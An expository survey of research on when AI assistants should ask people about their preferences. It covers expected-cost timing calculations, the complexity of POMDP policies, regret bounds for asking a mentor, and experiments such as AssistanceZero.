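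An agent that expects to learn more later also has a reason to keep its options open. Suppose the report agent can import sales figures by month or by calendar quarter, and the quarterly import costs 0.2 less. If the person turns out to want fiscal quarters, the agent has to redo the quarterly import at a cost of 3. The chance of this is 0.3, so the expected cost of redoing the import is 0.9, and the agent should choose monthly figures despite the extra 0.2. An acting module that treats its present belief as final would assign no value to this flexibility, so it would plan a calendar-quarter report and import the figures by quarter.

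A single policy can also leave out questions that don't matter for the task. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks its owner when to serve dinner, what colour to paint the house, and where to hide if Martians land. All three answers would give it information about the owner's preferences, but it only needs the first. A separate module for asking questions could identify which answer is needed only if it had information about what the acting module is likely to do. An assistant can postpone the question about Martians until the answer would affect its actions.

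The assistant can also learn from what people do during the same task. If someone starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl. With reward learning, the assistant could watch one whole baking session and help with the next, but it couldn't help during the first.

Shah and colleagues concluded that alternating the two modules, for example with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem. The acting module still chooses actions without accounting for future answers, so it might put apples in the crust just before the next round of questions. The learning module still has no information about which questions are relevant.

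They also show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, in which all communication comes before any action. So the best single policy, which can mix asking and acting, can never do worse than the best policy that asks everything first, because it could always follow the same plan. This guarantee applies only to optimal policies. Shah says that computing them is intractable and that the paper deliberately leaves that problem aside. A simple system that asks three sensible questions at the start could easily do better than a complex planner with a poor model of the person. The argument also doesn't establish how much a single policy gains, which depends on the task.

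### A ten-step task

Suppose the quarterly report takes ten steps. In the first four, the agent imports and cleans the monthly sales figures, which both versions of the report need. In the last six, it builds tables for one kind of quarter. The agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that the report should use calendar quarters and 0.3 that it should use fiscal quarters. There is a 50% chance that the files it reads during the first four steps will show which kind to use, and if they don't, its probabilities stay the same. Asking a question costs 1 and gets a correct answer immediately. Redoing a step also costs 1.

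If the agent asks before it starts, the extra cost is 1. If it waits until after step four, it needs to ask only half the time, so the expected extra cost is 0.5. If it doesn't ask until the end, it still finds the answer in the files half the time. Otherwise it builds calendar-quarter tables, asks whether they are right, which costs 1, and has a 0.3 chance of having to redo six steps. The expected extra cost is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 6) = 1.4, so asking in the middle is best.

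Now suppose the first four steps also depend on the kind of quarter, perhaps because the accounting system only exports totals that are already grouped. An agent that waits to ask has to guess the kind of quarter before it starts. It has a 0.3 chance of guessing wrong and having to redo four steps, which adds 1.2 to the cost of asking after step four, raising it to 1.7. Asking first still costs 1 and is now the best choice.

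In a third version, the first four steps again serve both goals, but redoing the tables costs only 1 because the agent can regenerate them automatically. The person will review the report anyway, so the review replaces the question. The agent has to redo the tables only if the files didn't settle the matter and its guess was wrong. The expected cost is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15, and the agent should leave the question to the end.

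| Version of the task | Ask first | Ask after step four | Ask at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four steps serve both goals | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| All ten steps depend on the goal | 1 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| First four steps serve both goals, redoing costs 1, and the person reviews the report anyway | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The person's preferences and the agent's initial belief are the same in all three versions. Only the structure of the work changes, and this alone makes it best to ask at the beginning in one version, in the middle in another, and at the end in the third.

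### What decides the timing

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, f the chance that the files settle the matter, and c the cost of a question. Let k be the number of steps among the first four that depend on the goal, and R the cost of redoing the last six. The expected extra costs are:

- Ask first: c
- Ask after step four: pk + (1 − f)c
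- Ask at the end: pk + (1 − f)(c + pR)

Waiting until after step four is better than asking first if pk is less than fc, that is, if the expected rework costs less than the agent saves by sometimes finding the answer itself. In the example, 0.3k has to be less than 0.5. If one of the first four steps depends on the goal, waiting costs 0.8 and the agent should still wait. If two do, waiting costs 1.1 and the agent should ask first. The agent's commitment is the share of the work done so far that depends on the missing information and may have to be redone. In the example, a commitment of one half after step four is already enough to make asking first better.

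The number of steps completed is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask. An agent may read files for 20 steps without committing itself to anything, but overwriting a database commits it completely, even in the first step.

If a question costs the same whenever the agent asks it, asking at the end never costs less than asking after step four, because the agent also risks having to redo the last six steps. Waiting until the end makes sense only if a late correction costs the person less than an early answer, as when the person would review the work anyway. If the review adds no cost, the agent should continue without asking after step four when pR is less than c. In the example, this means that redoing the tables must cost less than about 3.3. At the original cost of 6, relying on the review would cost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for asking after step four.

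If a step is irreversible, R can be far larger than the cost of the work. Suppose the last step sends the report to the board, and correcting a wrong one afterwards costs 50. Leaving the correction until then would cost 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 7.5 on average. This is a reason to check before sending, but if the tables take seconds to regenerate, the agent can still build them on a guess and ask while they are a draft.

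In the first version of the task, waiting is worthwhile only because the agent might learn the answer without asking. If the files contained nothing useful, asking after step four would cost 1, the same as asking first. Reading the files also adds no cost in the example, because the work requires it. If the agent had to search specially for the answer, and the search cost more than 0.5, it should ask at the start.

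So far the person has answered at once. Suppose instead that a reply takes as long as three steps of work, that each step the agent spends idle costs 0.5, and that the chance of finding the answer in the files is spread evenly over the first four steps, at 12.5% each. If the agent asks after step four, it is idle until the reply arrives, and the expected cost rises to 0.5 × (1 + 1.5) = 1.25. If it asks after step one, it can do the next three steps while it waits. There is an 87.5% chance that it still needs to ask at that point, so the expected cost is 0.875. This is lower than the cost of asking at the very start, which is 1, or after steps two or three, which is 1 and 1.125. The best time to ask is therefore just early enough for the reply to arrive before the agent has to commit. If idle time cost less than 0.25 per step, it would be better to wait until after step four.

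This calculation includes the burden of the question even if the agent finds the answer in the files before the person replies. Asking early is even more attractive if the agent can withdraw the question, as in Wang and colleagues' model.

Timing can also affect the quality of the answer. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) points out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when people know least about what the agent needs from them. The paper is about training, but the same can happen with a report. Someone who hasn't seen any figures may not understand why the kind of quarter matters.

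Even a modest error rate can remove the advantage of asking first. In the version where all ten steps depend on the goal, suppose that an answer at the start is wrong 10% of the time and an answer after step four is always right. If the agent asks first, it discovers half of the wrong answers from the files after step four and has to redo four steps. It discovers the other half from the review at the end and has to redo all ten. These errors add 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 to the cost of asking first, bringing it to 1.7, the same as asking after step four. An early question is most useful if the person can already answer it well, which is more likely for a report's purpose than for details of its layout.

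### When there is no interview beforehand

Some assistants meet each person only once and have no chance to interview them first. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) gives the example of a tour guide who suggests climbing a hill for the view, notices that the tourist looks tired, and offers a café instead. A questionnaire at the start of the tour would probably have missed this change in preference, because the tourist wasn't tired yet.

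Their planner prepares a branching plan before the tour. It treats the visitor's tastes, such as whether they like the outdoors, as unknown facts with a limited number of possible values. An elicitation action reveals one of these facts at a cost, either through a question or by observing how the visitor reacts, and the plan then branches on the result. For each possible type of visitor, the planner adds up the value of the sights on the tour and subtracts the cost of all actions, including questions. It then sums these totals, which treats all types as equally likely. The designer can also limit when a question is available, for example by letting the guide ask about museums only at a museum.

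Planning every branch in full was feasible only for small problems, so Lindsay and colleagues used a planner that chooses the answers to its own questions, as if they were actions. Suppose a pub visit is worth 40 to a sociable visitor and 20 to anyone else. The planner could send everyone to the pub and choose "sociable" as everyone's answer at the end of the tour, so it had no reason to ask. Lindsay and colleagues solved this by counting the value of each stop on arrival. If the planner hasn't yet found out whether the visitor is sociable, the pub counts for the average of 30 or, in another version, the minimum of 20. It can count for 40 only if the planner asks first.

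They compared this planner with one that never asked and used average values throughout. The costs they report include the value of anything the plan leaves out.

| Task | Cost reduction with limits on when to ask | Cost reduction without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tour guide | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Giving instructions | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Rover with an interested operator | 6.7% | 9.4% |

The limits reduced the benefit by between one and three percentage points. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that if one preference largely determines the best plan from the beginning, the agent might do better to ask about it upfront, with a higher penalty for asking that reflects the effect on the interaction. The ten-step task with early commitment is such a case.

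The visitors in these tests were simulated, and their tastes always matched the planner's model. Since the other planner never asked anything, the results show how much asking during a tour helps compared with not asking, but not whether it is better than an interview at the start. An interview would probably have done well, because these visitors knew their tastes from the beginning and never got tired.

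## Why the optimal asking policy is hard to compute

A POMDP defines the best moment to ask, but the computation needed to find that moment quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. Lindsay and colleagues could plan every branch of a tour only for small problems, and Shah and colleagues did not try to compute an optimal policy. The quality of the result also depends on how accurate the model of the person is, and much of that model is guesswork.

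### How fast the possibilities multiply

A POMDP policy has to specify an action for every belief state the system might reach. Beliefs about a utility function form a continuous space, so no program can list them all. From a fixed starting belief, a system with a limited set of questions can reach only a finite number of beliefs, but that number can be very large.

Suppose a system has 20 yes-or-no questions and time to ask ten. Each step allows 40 combinations of a question and an answer, so there are about 10^16 possible conversations if the system can repeat questions. A complete plan specifies the next question after every possible series of answers. This requires 1,023 choices with 20 options each, so there are about 10^1331 possible plans.

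A program can find the optimal policy without trying every policy, because the Bellman equations let it work out the best action for each belief once and reuse the result. The person's preferences also stay the same during the conversation, so if each answer depends only on those preferences, the belief depends only on which questions the person has answered and how, not on the order. If each yes-or-no question is asked at most once, it is either unanswered, answered yes or answered no. Twenty questions therefore give at most 3^20 beliefs, or about 3.5 billion, which a large computer could handle, but 40 questions give up to about 10^19. An assistant that also works on the task has to consider each of these beliefs together with each possible state of the work.

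### What complexity theory adds

These numbers describe one method, and a cleverer one might avoid them. Complexity theory studies whether such a method can exist by sorting problems into classes, based on how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem's description. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most researchers expect that NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

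Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process is P-complete, so an algorithm can do it in polynomial time. If part of the state is hidden and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and they describe it as even less likely than the NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time solution.

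Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. No program can correctly determine, for every such POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. This matters less for preference queries, because the penalty for asking keeps conversations short. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each question subtracts 0.02, a policy that asks more than 50 questions on average loses more than it could gain. The PSPACE result is therefore more relevant.

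Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be close to the best one is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best.

A designer could also limit the search to policies with short descriptions, such as questionnaires with a few branches. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this makes the problem easier than PSPACE-complete. But even calculating the expected reward of one small policy is PP-complete, where PP is a class between NP and PSPACE.

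All of these results concern the worst case. They show that some POMDPs are hard to solve, but Boutilier's ring example has an exact solution that fits on a page. Preference problems could be an easier special case because the hidden part, the person's preferences, never changes.

### A goal that never changes

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that finding the best policy for a hidden-goal MDP (a model like the assistant POMDP) is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a deterministic outcome. Deterministic outcomes lower the complexity of general POMDPs to NP-complete, but not that of hidden-goal MDPs, because the person's choice of actions can still be random.

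The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle consists of a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 or switch 4 is on". The assistant and a random process alternate in setting the switches, and the task is to determine whether the assistant can make every condition true whatever the random settings are. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle was PSPACE-complete.

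In the assistance version, the person secretly picks one condition as their goal and sets their switches by tossing a coin. The assistant sets the other switches and earns a reward of 1 if the person's condition holds at the end. It is certain to earn this reward only if its plan makes every condition true however the coins land, so finding the best policy solves the puzzle.

Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological, because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. The assistant in the proof also can't ask questions. If it could ask which condition the person picked, it could then satisfy that condition with one of its own switches (assuming that every condition involves at least one). But if the question has a small enough cost, deciding whether to ask is as hard as solving the puzzle, because the best policy is to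 ask only when no plan can satisfy every condition.

To find easier cases, Fern and Tadepalli restricted the model. In their helper-action MDP, the assistant makes a suggestion before each of the person's actions, such as a shortcut to the folder where the person may want to save a file. The person is competent without help, always accepts a suggestion that suits the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring one that doesn't. Each accepted suggestion earns a reward of 1.

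| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Fully visible state | P-complete |
| Hidden state, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden state, no chance events | NP-complete |
| Hidden goal, no chance events in the world | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, chance events in the world | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper actions, no chance events, a few acceptable actions at each step | NP-complete |
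| Helper actions, no chance events, one acceptable action at each step | In P |

The last two rows concern minimizing the worst-case number of rejected suggestions, and the others concern expected reward. If the person has only one acceptable action at each step, a myopic policy also achieves the best expected reward, even in a world with chance events. The person will do the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so the assistant learns the same amount from any suggestion and planning ahead doesn't help. When several actions are acceptable, a suggestion can influence which one the person takes, and therefore what the assistant learns.

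### A simple policy with a guarantee

Fern and Tadepalli found a myopic policy that comes close to the best possible result for all helper-action problems, including the PSPACE-complete ones. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. For each possible suggestion, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which the person would accept that suggestion, then makes the suggestion with the highest total.

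Its regret is the number of suggestions that the person rejects, since an assistant that knew the goal would never have one rejected. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior, which is the average uncertainty about the goal in bits:

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g))

Every rejection at least halves the total probability of the goals still on the list. Suppose the assistant suggests action a and the person takes action b instead. The remaining goals must fit b but not a, because the person would have accepted a if it had suited their goal. The assistant chose a because the goals that fit it had at least as much total probability as those that fit b. So the remaining goals have no more total probability than the ones just ruled out.

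After n rejections, the list therefore has a total probability of at most 1/2^n. The true goal g is always on it, so 1/2^n can't fall below P(g), and n can't exceed log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this bound over the possible goals shows that the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goal distribution.

For example, a person who uses 1,024 folders equally often will reject at most ten suggestions before the assistant finds the right one. If one folder accounts for half of all uses and the rest are equally likely, the bound on the average falls to six. An assistant that wrongly treats all 1,024 as equally likely still gets at most ten rejections. More generally, a wrong prior raises the bound on the average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one, which is four bits here. There isn't much room for improvement, since Fern and Tadepalli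 constructed a problem with 1,024 goals in which every policy averages at least five rejections.

In Boutilier's ring example, a question had no value by itself, so a myopic policy never asked. In the helper-action model, each suggestion is both an attempt to help and a test of the assistant's guess, so the assistant never has to take a separate action just to gather information.

That works for autocomplete, one of Fern and Tadepalli's examples. But when an agent prepares a report alone, ten rejected proposals would annoy the user, and building the wrong table wastes work. The guarantee doesn't cover questions with a cost or work that the agent may have to redo. Fern and colleagues suggested a short search to handle questions but didn't test it. In the tests they did run, searching further ahead improved performance slightly but took significantly more computation.

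### Exact answers to the wrong problem

The difficulties so far arise even when the assistant knows the model. In practice, it doesn't know how likely each preference is, how reliably the person answers, or how much a question costs them. Fern and colleagues list this as one of the two main obstacles to their approach, along with computation, because a designer can't know in advance who will use an assistant. Their assistant starts by assuming that people act almost optimally for their goals and adjusts this assumption as it watches them.

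An agent can calculate perfectly and still make a bad choice if its model is wrong. In the quarterly report example, the probability that the person wants calendar quarters is 0.7, and the right report is worth 10. The agent assumes that answers are right 90% of the time, so it values an answer at 2 and asks at a cost of 1. But suppose it words the question as "Calendar quarters, right?", and many people agree without thinking. People who want calendar quarters say so 95% of the time, but only 30% of those who want fiscal quarters object. If the agent follows the answer it gets, the report is right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.755. After the cost of the question, the result is worth 6.55, which is less than the 8 the agent expected and the 7 it would have got by guessing.

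An AI system could try to learn a person's habits along with their preferences, but the two are hard to separate. Suppose a tourist turns down every museum that a planner suggests, and all the museums are far from the current route. The tourist may dislike museums, or may refuse to consider anything that would change the route much, and the planner can't tell which from more refusals of the same kind. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it isn't always possible to identify both a person's biases and their reward function from observations. It also cites Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that biases can make behavior more informative about what someone wants, but that a wrong model of the biases can lead to poor conclusions.

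De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that keeps a joint belief about a person's tastes and biases. It recommends actions, which the person can ignore. It chooses them using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, focusing on the promising ones. Before each simulation, the assistant draws one possible person from this belief and predicts how that person would react. The assistant can learn from recommendations that different people would react to differently, and the search takes this benefit into account without listing every possible belief.

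In one test, simulated tourists chose from 100 sights for a day trip. About half had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse any sight more than 500 meters from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the advising assistant with several others, including one that first asked the tourist a series of questions about which of two trips they preferred and then planned the whole trip itself. From 18 interactions onward, tourists who received advice had significantly better trips than those with any other assistant. When the advising assistant could also change the plan directly, its tourists had better trips from eight interactions onward.

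The assistant that asked questions also took control away from the tourist, who could no longer reject a bad choice, so this isn't a clean comparison of asking early with learning along the way. A narrower test shows the importance of the model more clearly. Versions of the advising assistant that assumed every tourist had the anchoring bias, or that none did, were significantly worse after 11 interactions than the version that learned whether each tourist had it.

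In a second test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make. Managers earned 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice, close to the 187.6 that an automatic system earned when it knew the true reward function. But when the manager could act only a few times, automating everything using the prior worked best.

The simulated people in both tests followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that their experiments don't cover errors in that model, and that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. Their results therefore show that an assistant can learn which of several known biases someone has, but not that it can handle a bias its designer didn't think of.

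### When the person has a model of the assistant

People also adapt to what they think the agent knows. Suppose someone mentions the company's fiscal year in passing and assumes the agent has understood which quarters to use. Their later silence means something different from the silence of a person who never raised the subject. To interpret it, the agent has to estimate what the person thinks it already knows.

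*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) proposes modeling this with an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), whose hidden state includes a model of the other party. If that party is also modeled as an I-POMDP, its hidden state includes a model of the first party, and so on. The designer has to end the chain with a simple model that doesn't reason about anyone else.

Woodward and Wood expect that a robot using this method would interrupt a teacher to say that it already understands one topic but not another, or to check whether it heard an instruction correctly. They also expect that it would often stay silent, because an interruption could stop the teacher from giving useful information.

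The computation grows exponentially with the number of levels, the number of steps planned ahead, and the complexity of the state. Woodward and Wood suggest sampling a limited number of possibilities at each stage, but they knew of no effective way to limit the growth that comes from planning ahead. They leave open how many levels a robot needs. Each additional level also requires assumptions about what people think of the robot, which are even harder to check than assumptions about what people want.

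### Large problems without questions

Despite these obstacles, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The task has about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. Both gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

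A standard reinforcement learning method, which adjusts a policy by trial and error, almost completely failed. Early in training, the assistant's blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even with several modifications to the method, the assistant built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which type of block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, and how well the game will go. It also proposes actions, which a tree search improves on by using these predictions to look ahead. The network then learns from the search results.

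The assistant predicts the probability of each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, so it never has to list all 10^400 possible houses. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block because the reward counts each block separately. Goals that can't be broken into parts this way might be much harder to handle.

In simulation, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so most of the computation can happen before anyone uses the assistant.

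Sixteen people then tested AssistanceZero, each building the same house alone and with three assistants. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an experienced human player. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study was small and covered one game, but it tested an approximate solution on real people, which few papers in this area do.

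The results also depended on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated builders. Two of these chose actions only to maximize the reward and finished about 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these two performed worst when paired with the full range of simulated builders. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

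AssistanceZero learns from watching the person build and from corrections, without asking questions. For example, if it makes the walls too high and the person removes one block, it removes the rest of the extra layer. Guessing is reasonable in Minecraft because a correction takes only a moment. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that future work could apply the method to language models by treating messages as actions, which they expect would reward clarifying questions.

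Their method has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides one for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In each round, the person acts on a preference that only they can see, and the assistant responds with a single action. If there are ten possible preferences and each side has five actions, there are already 5^15, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies.

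The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair, minus an error. The total error grows with the number of rounds T roughly as T^(3/4), so the average error per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). Making the average error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two players share a code from the start for translating the person's actions into assistant policies.

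Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% with a comparably small error, unless RP equals NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized program can solve with a limited chance of error in one direction, and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP. The limit applies even if a single planner chooses both players' policies, so it doesn't come from communication difficulties. It is a worst-case limit, and an algorithm can do much better in a particular game.

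The guarantee is limited in practice. With five actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the average error stays above 1, the highest possible reward in a round, for about 390,000 rounds. The guarantee also requires that the person follow an algorithm designed for the purpose, which real people won't do, and that their preference not change in response to what the assistant has done.

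This assistant doesn't ask questions either. It sees the person's action before it responds and the reward afterwards. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026), the helper doesn't even see the reward. The algorithm provably converges to optimal policies through repeated interaction, without inferring what the other agent wants. Both methods learn over many rounds of the same interaction, so they are little help to someone who needs one quarterly report.

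## Bounds on how many questions are needed

Even when an agent can't compute the best policy, it may be possible to guarantee that it won't ask too often or do too badly. Such guarantees cover every problem of a given type, so they don't depend on a correct prior over what the person wants. They are stated in terms of regret, which is generally the gap between an agent's results and those of a reference policy, such as an expert's. Fern and Tadepalli measured regret by counting rejected suggestions.

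In this sense, an agent learns successfully if its average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. Its query rate can also go to zero, even if it never stops asking. For example, an agent that asks √T questions asks 10 in 100 steps and 100 in 10,000, so its query rate falls from 10% to 1%. Researchers call the number of questions sublinear when the query rate goes to zero.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

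Most algorithms with low regret try every possible behavior and keep what works, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose mistakes can be irreparable. In each step, the agent sees a situation and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that step, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole task without one. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

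Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero, and not just the average, because a small risk in every step adds up over a long task. They also want the query rate to go to zero. To make use of earlier answers, they assume what they call local generalization: copying the mentor's action from a similar situation does limited harm. If x is the present situation, x′ an earlier one, π the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, then

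|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Even with this assumption, their general result is negative. For any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In other words, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It never asks about at least 90% of the sections and has to guess in them, so it is wrong in about 450,000 steps. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but over all those steps the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe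 is about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000.

This theorem implies that an agent must query at a linear rate, meaning in some fixed share of all steps, only if the mentor's policy could be anything. A common summary of the theorem omits this condition. In the proof, the number of sections rises with the length of the task, so the mentor's policy gets more complicated the longer the agent works. If there were always 10,000 sections and the agent knew their boundaries, it would never need more than 10,000 questions, one per section, however long the task.

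The second half of the paper covers mentors whose policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. There, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the query rate go to zero. They use two standard measures of simplicity:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are somewhat random and don't cluster too heavily.
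- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The proof requires it to be finite if an adversary picks every situation.

A rule with one unknown cutoff between 0 and 1 has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep picking situations close to where the cutoff might be.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It asks at random from time to time, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks when it has no record of the mentor taking its intended action in a similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

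*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) later improved the bound on questions, but its bound on regret is slightly weaker. Both sets of bounds depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows how many times longer a task must be to halve each bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Query rate (2024) | Query rate (2025) | Regret (2024) | Regret (2025) |
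|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |

The guarantee is therefore of little practical use with ten dimensions. An agent may do much better than its bound, but neither paper tests this on a real task.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophes, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. An agent can't do this without help, because if one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, it can't tell which is which. Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from the state it has reached, so an agent can count as successful even after causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's whole path with the one the mentor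 would have taken, and still prove that regret and the number of questions both grow sublinearly.

A mentor shows an action for one situation, such as building a particular table in fiscal quarters, but a person answering a preference query can give a rule for every later table, such as "I always want fiscal quarters." One preference query may therefore replace many demonstrations, so the negative theorem doesn't set a minimum number of preference queries in general. Yes-or-no questions wouldn't help in the proof's example, though, because the right action in each of the 10,000 sections is a separate yes-or-no choice.

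In other cases the mentor is more useful, because people can know what they want without knowing which action is safe. But regret is measured against the mentor, who may be wrong about what the user wants. If the mentor would use calendar quarters and the user wants fiscal ones, an agent with no regret delivers the wrong report every time.

### Paying early and then stopping

Plaut and colleagues count questions separately from regret because they see no clear way to choose an exchange rate between them. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, set a price. Their agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards. It receives the reward each time but sees it only if it pays a cost c, for example because a person has to evaluate the result. Over n rounds, its regret is

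Regret = E[Σ (μ\* − R_t + c·Q_t)]

where μ\* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

The best strategy is to ask in every round up to some point and never after that. If the agent doesn't ask in one round, it knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so asking can't become worthwhile later.

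The same reasoning applies to a preference that lasts. Suppose the report agent will prepare 50 reports for the same person, and knowing which quarters to use is worth 3 per report. If asking is justified only when the answer is worth more than 5, an agent with a single report should guess. Before the first of 50 reports, the answer is worth 150, but with ten left it is worth only 30. An agent that expects to work with someone for a long time should therefore ask more at the start than the first task alone would justify.

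Waiting was better in the ten-step task because the files might have answered the question, but Krueger and colleagues' agent learns about rewards only by asking. Permanently ending its queries also makes sense only if preferences stay the same.

How long the agent should keep querying depends on how close the options are. Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. Querying for them adds c/Δ² to the regret, while never finding out which option is better adds up to nΔ. The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret is then proportional to n^(2/3). In the ordinary problem, where the agent sees rewards without querying, the same observations add only Δ each, or 1/Δ in total, and the worst-case regret is proportional to n^(1/2).

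In this worst case, the agent asks roughly (n/c)^(2/3) questions in n rounds, where c is the cost per question. With c = 1 and constant factors left out, that is 100 questions in 1,000 rounds, or 10,000 in a million. So a longer horizon justifies more questions in total but fewer per round.

As in Boutilier's ring example, a myopic agent stops too soon because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. The exact calculation is impractical because, for rewards of 0 or 1, it involves on the order of n^(2K) states with K options and n rounds, or 10^48 for six options and 10,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change which option looks best, and let the agent keep observing as long as the total cost of those observations is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations, this rule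 was never quite the best, but it was more robust than the alternatives to changes in the cost.

In a task with many states, some rewards are never worth asking about. Every game of chess, for example, begins from the same position, so the reward for that position doesn't affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the last two states are worth asking about. Their method made the number of questions about each state proportional to the value of information and the number of episodes left, and inversely proportional to the cost of asking. It did better than the alternatives in the corridor, but it asked too much in another environment and too little in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. They describe the work as preliminary.

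Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the opposite case, where a path forks early. Every later reward then affects the first choice, so the agent should ask about all of them. An agent that doesn't yet know its surroundings may also benefit from exploring before it asks about rewards, since it can learn how the world works without asking. The rule "ask early" is therefore exact for repeated choices among fixed options, but only a rough guide elsewhere.

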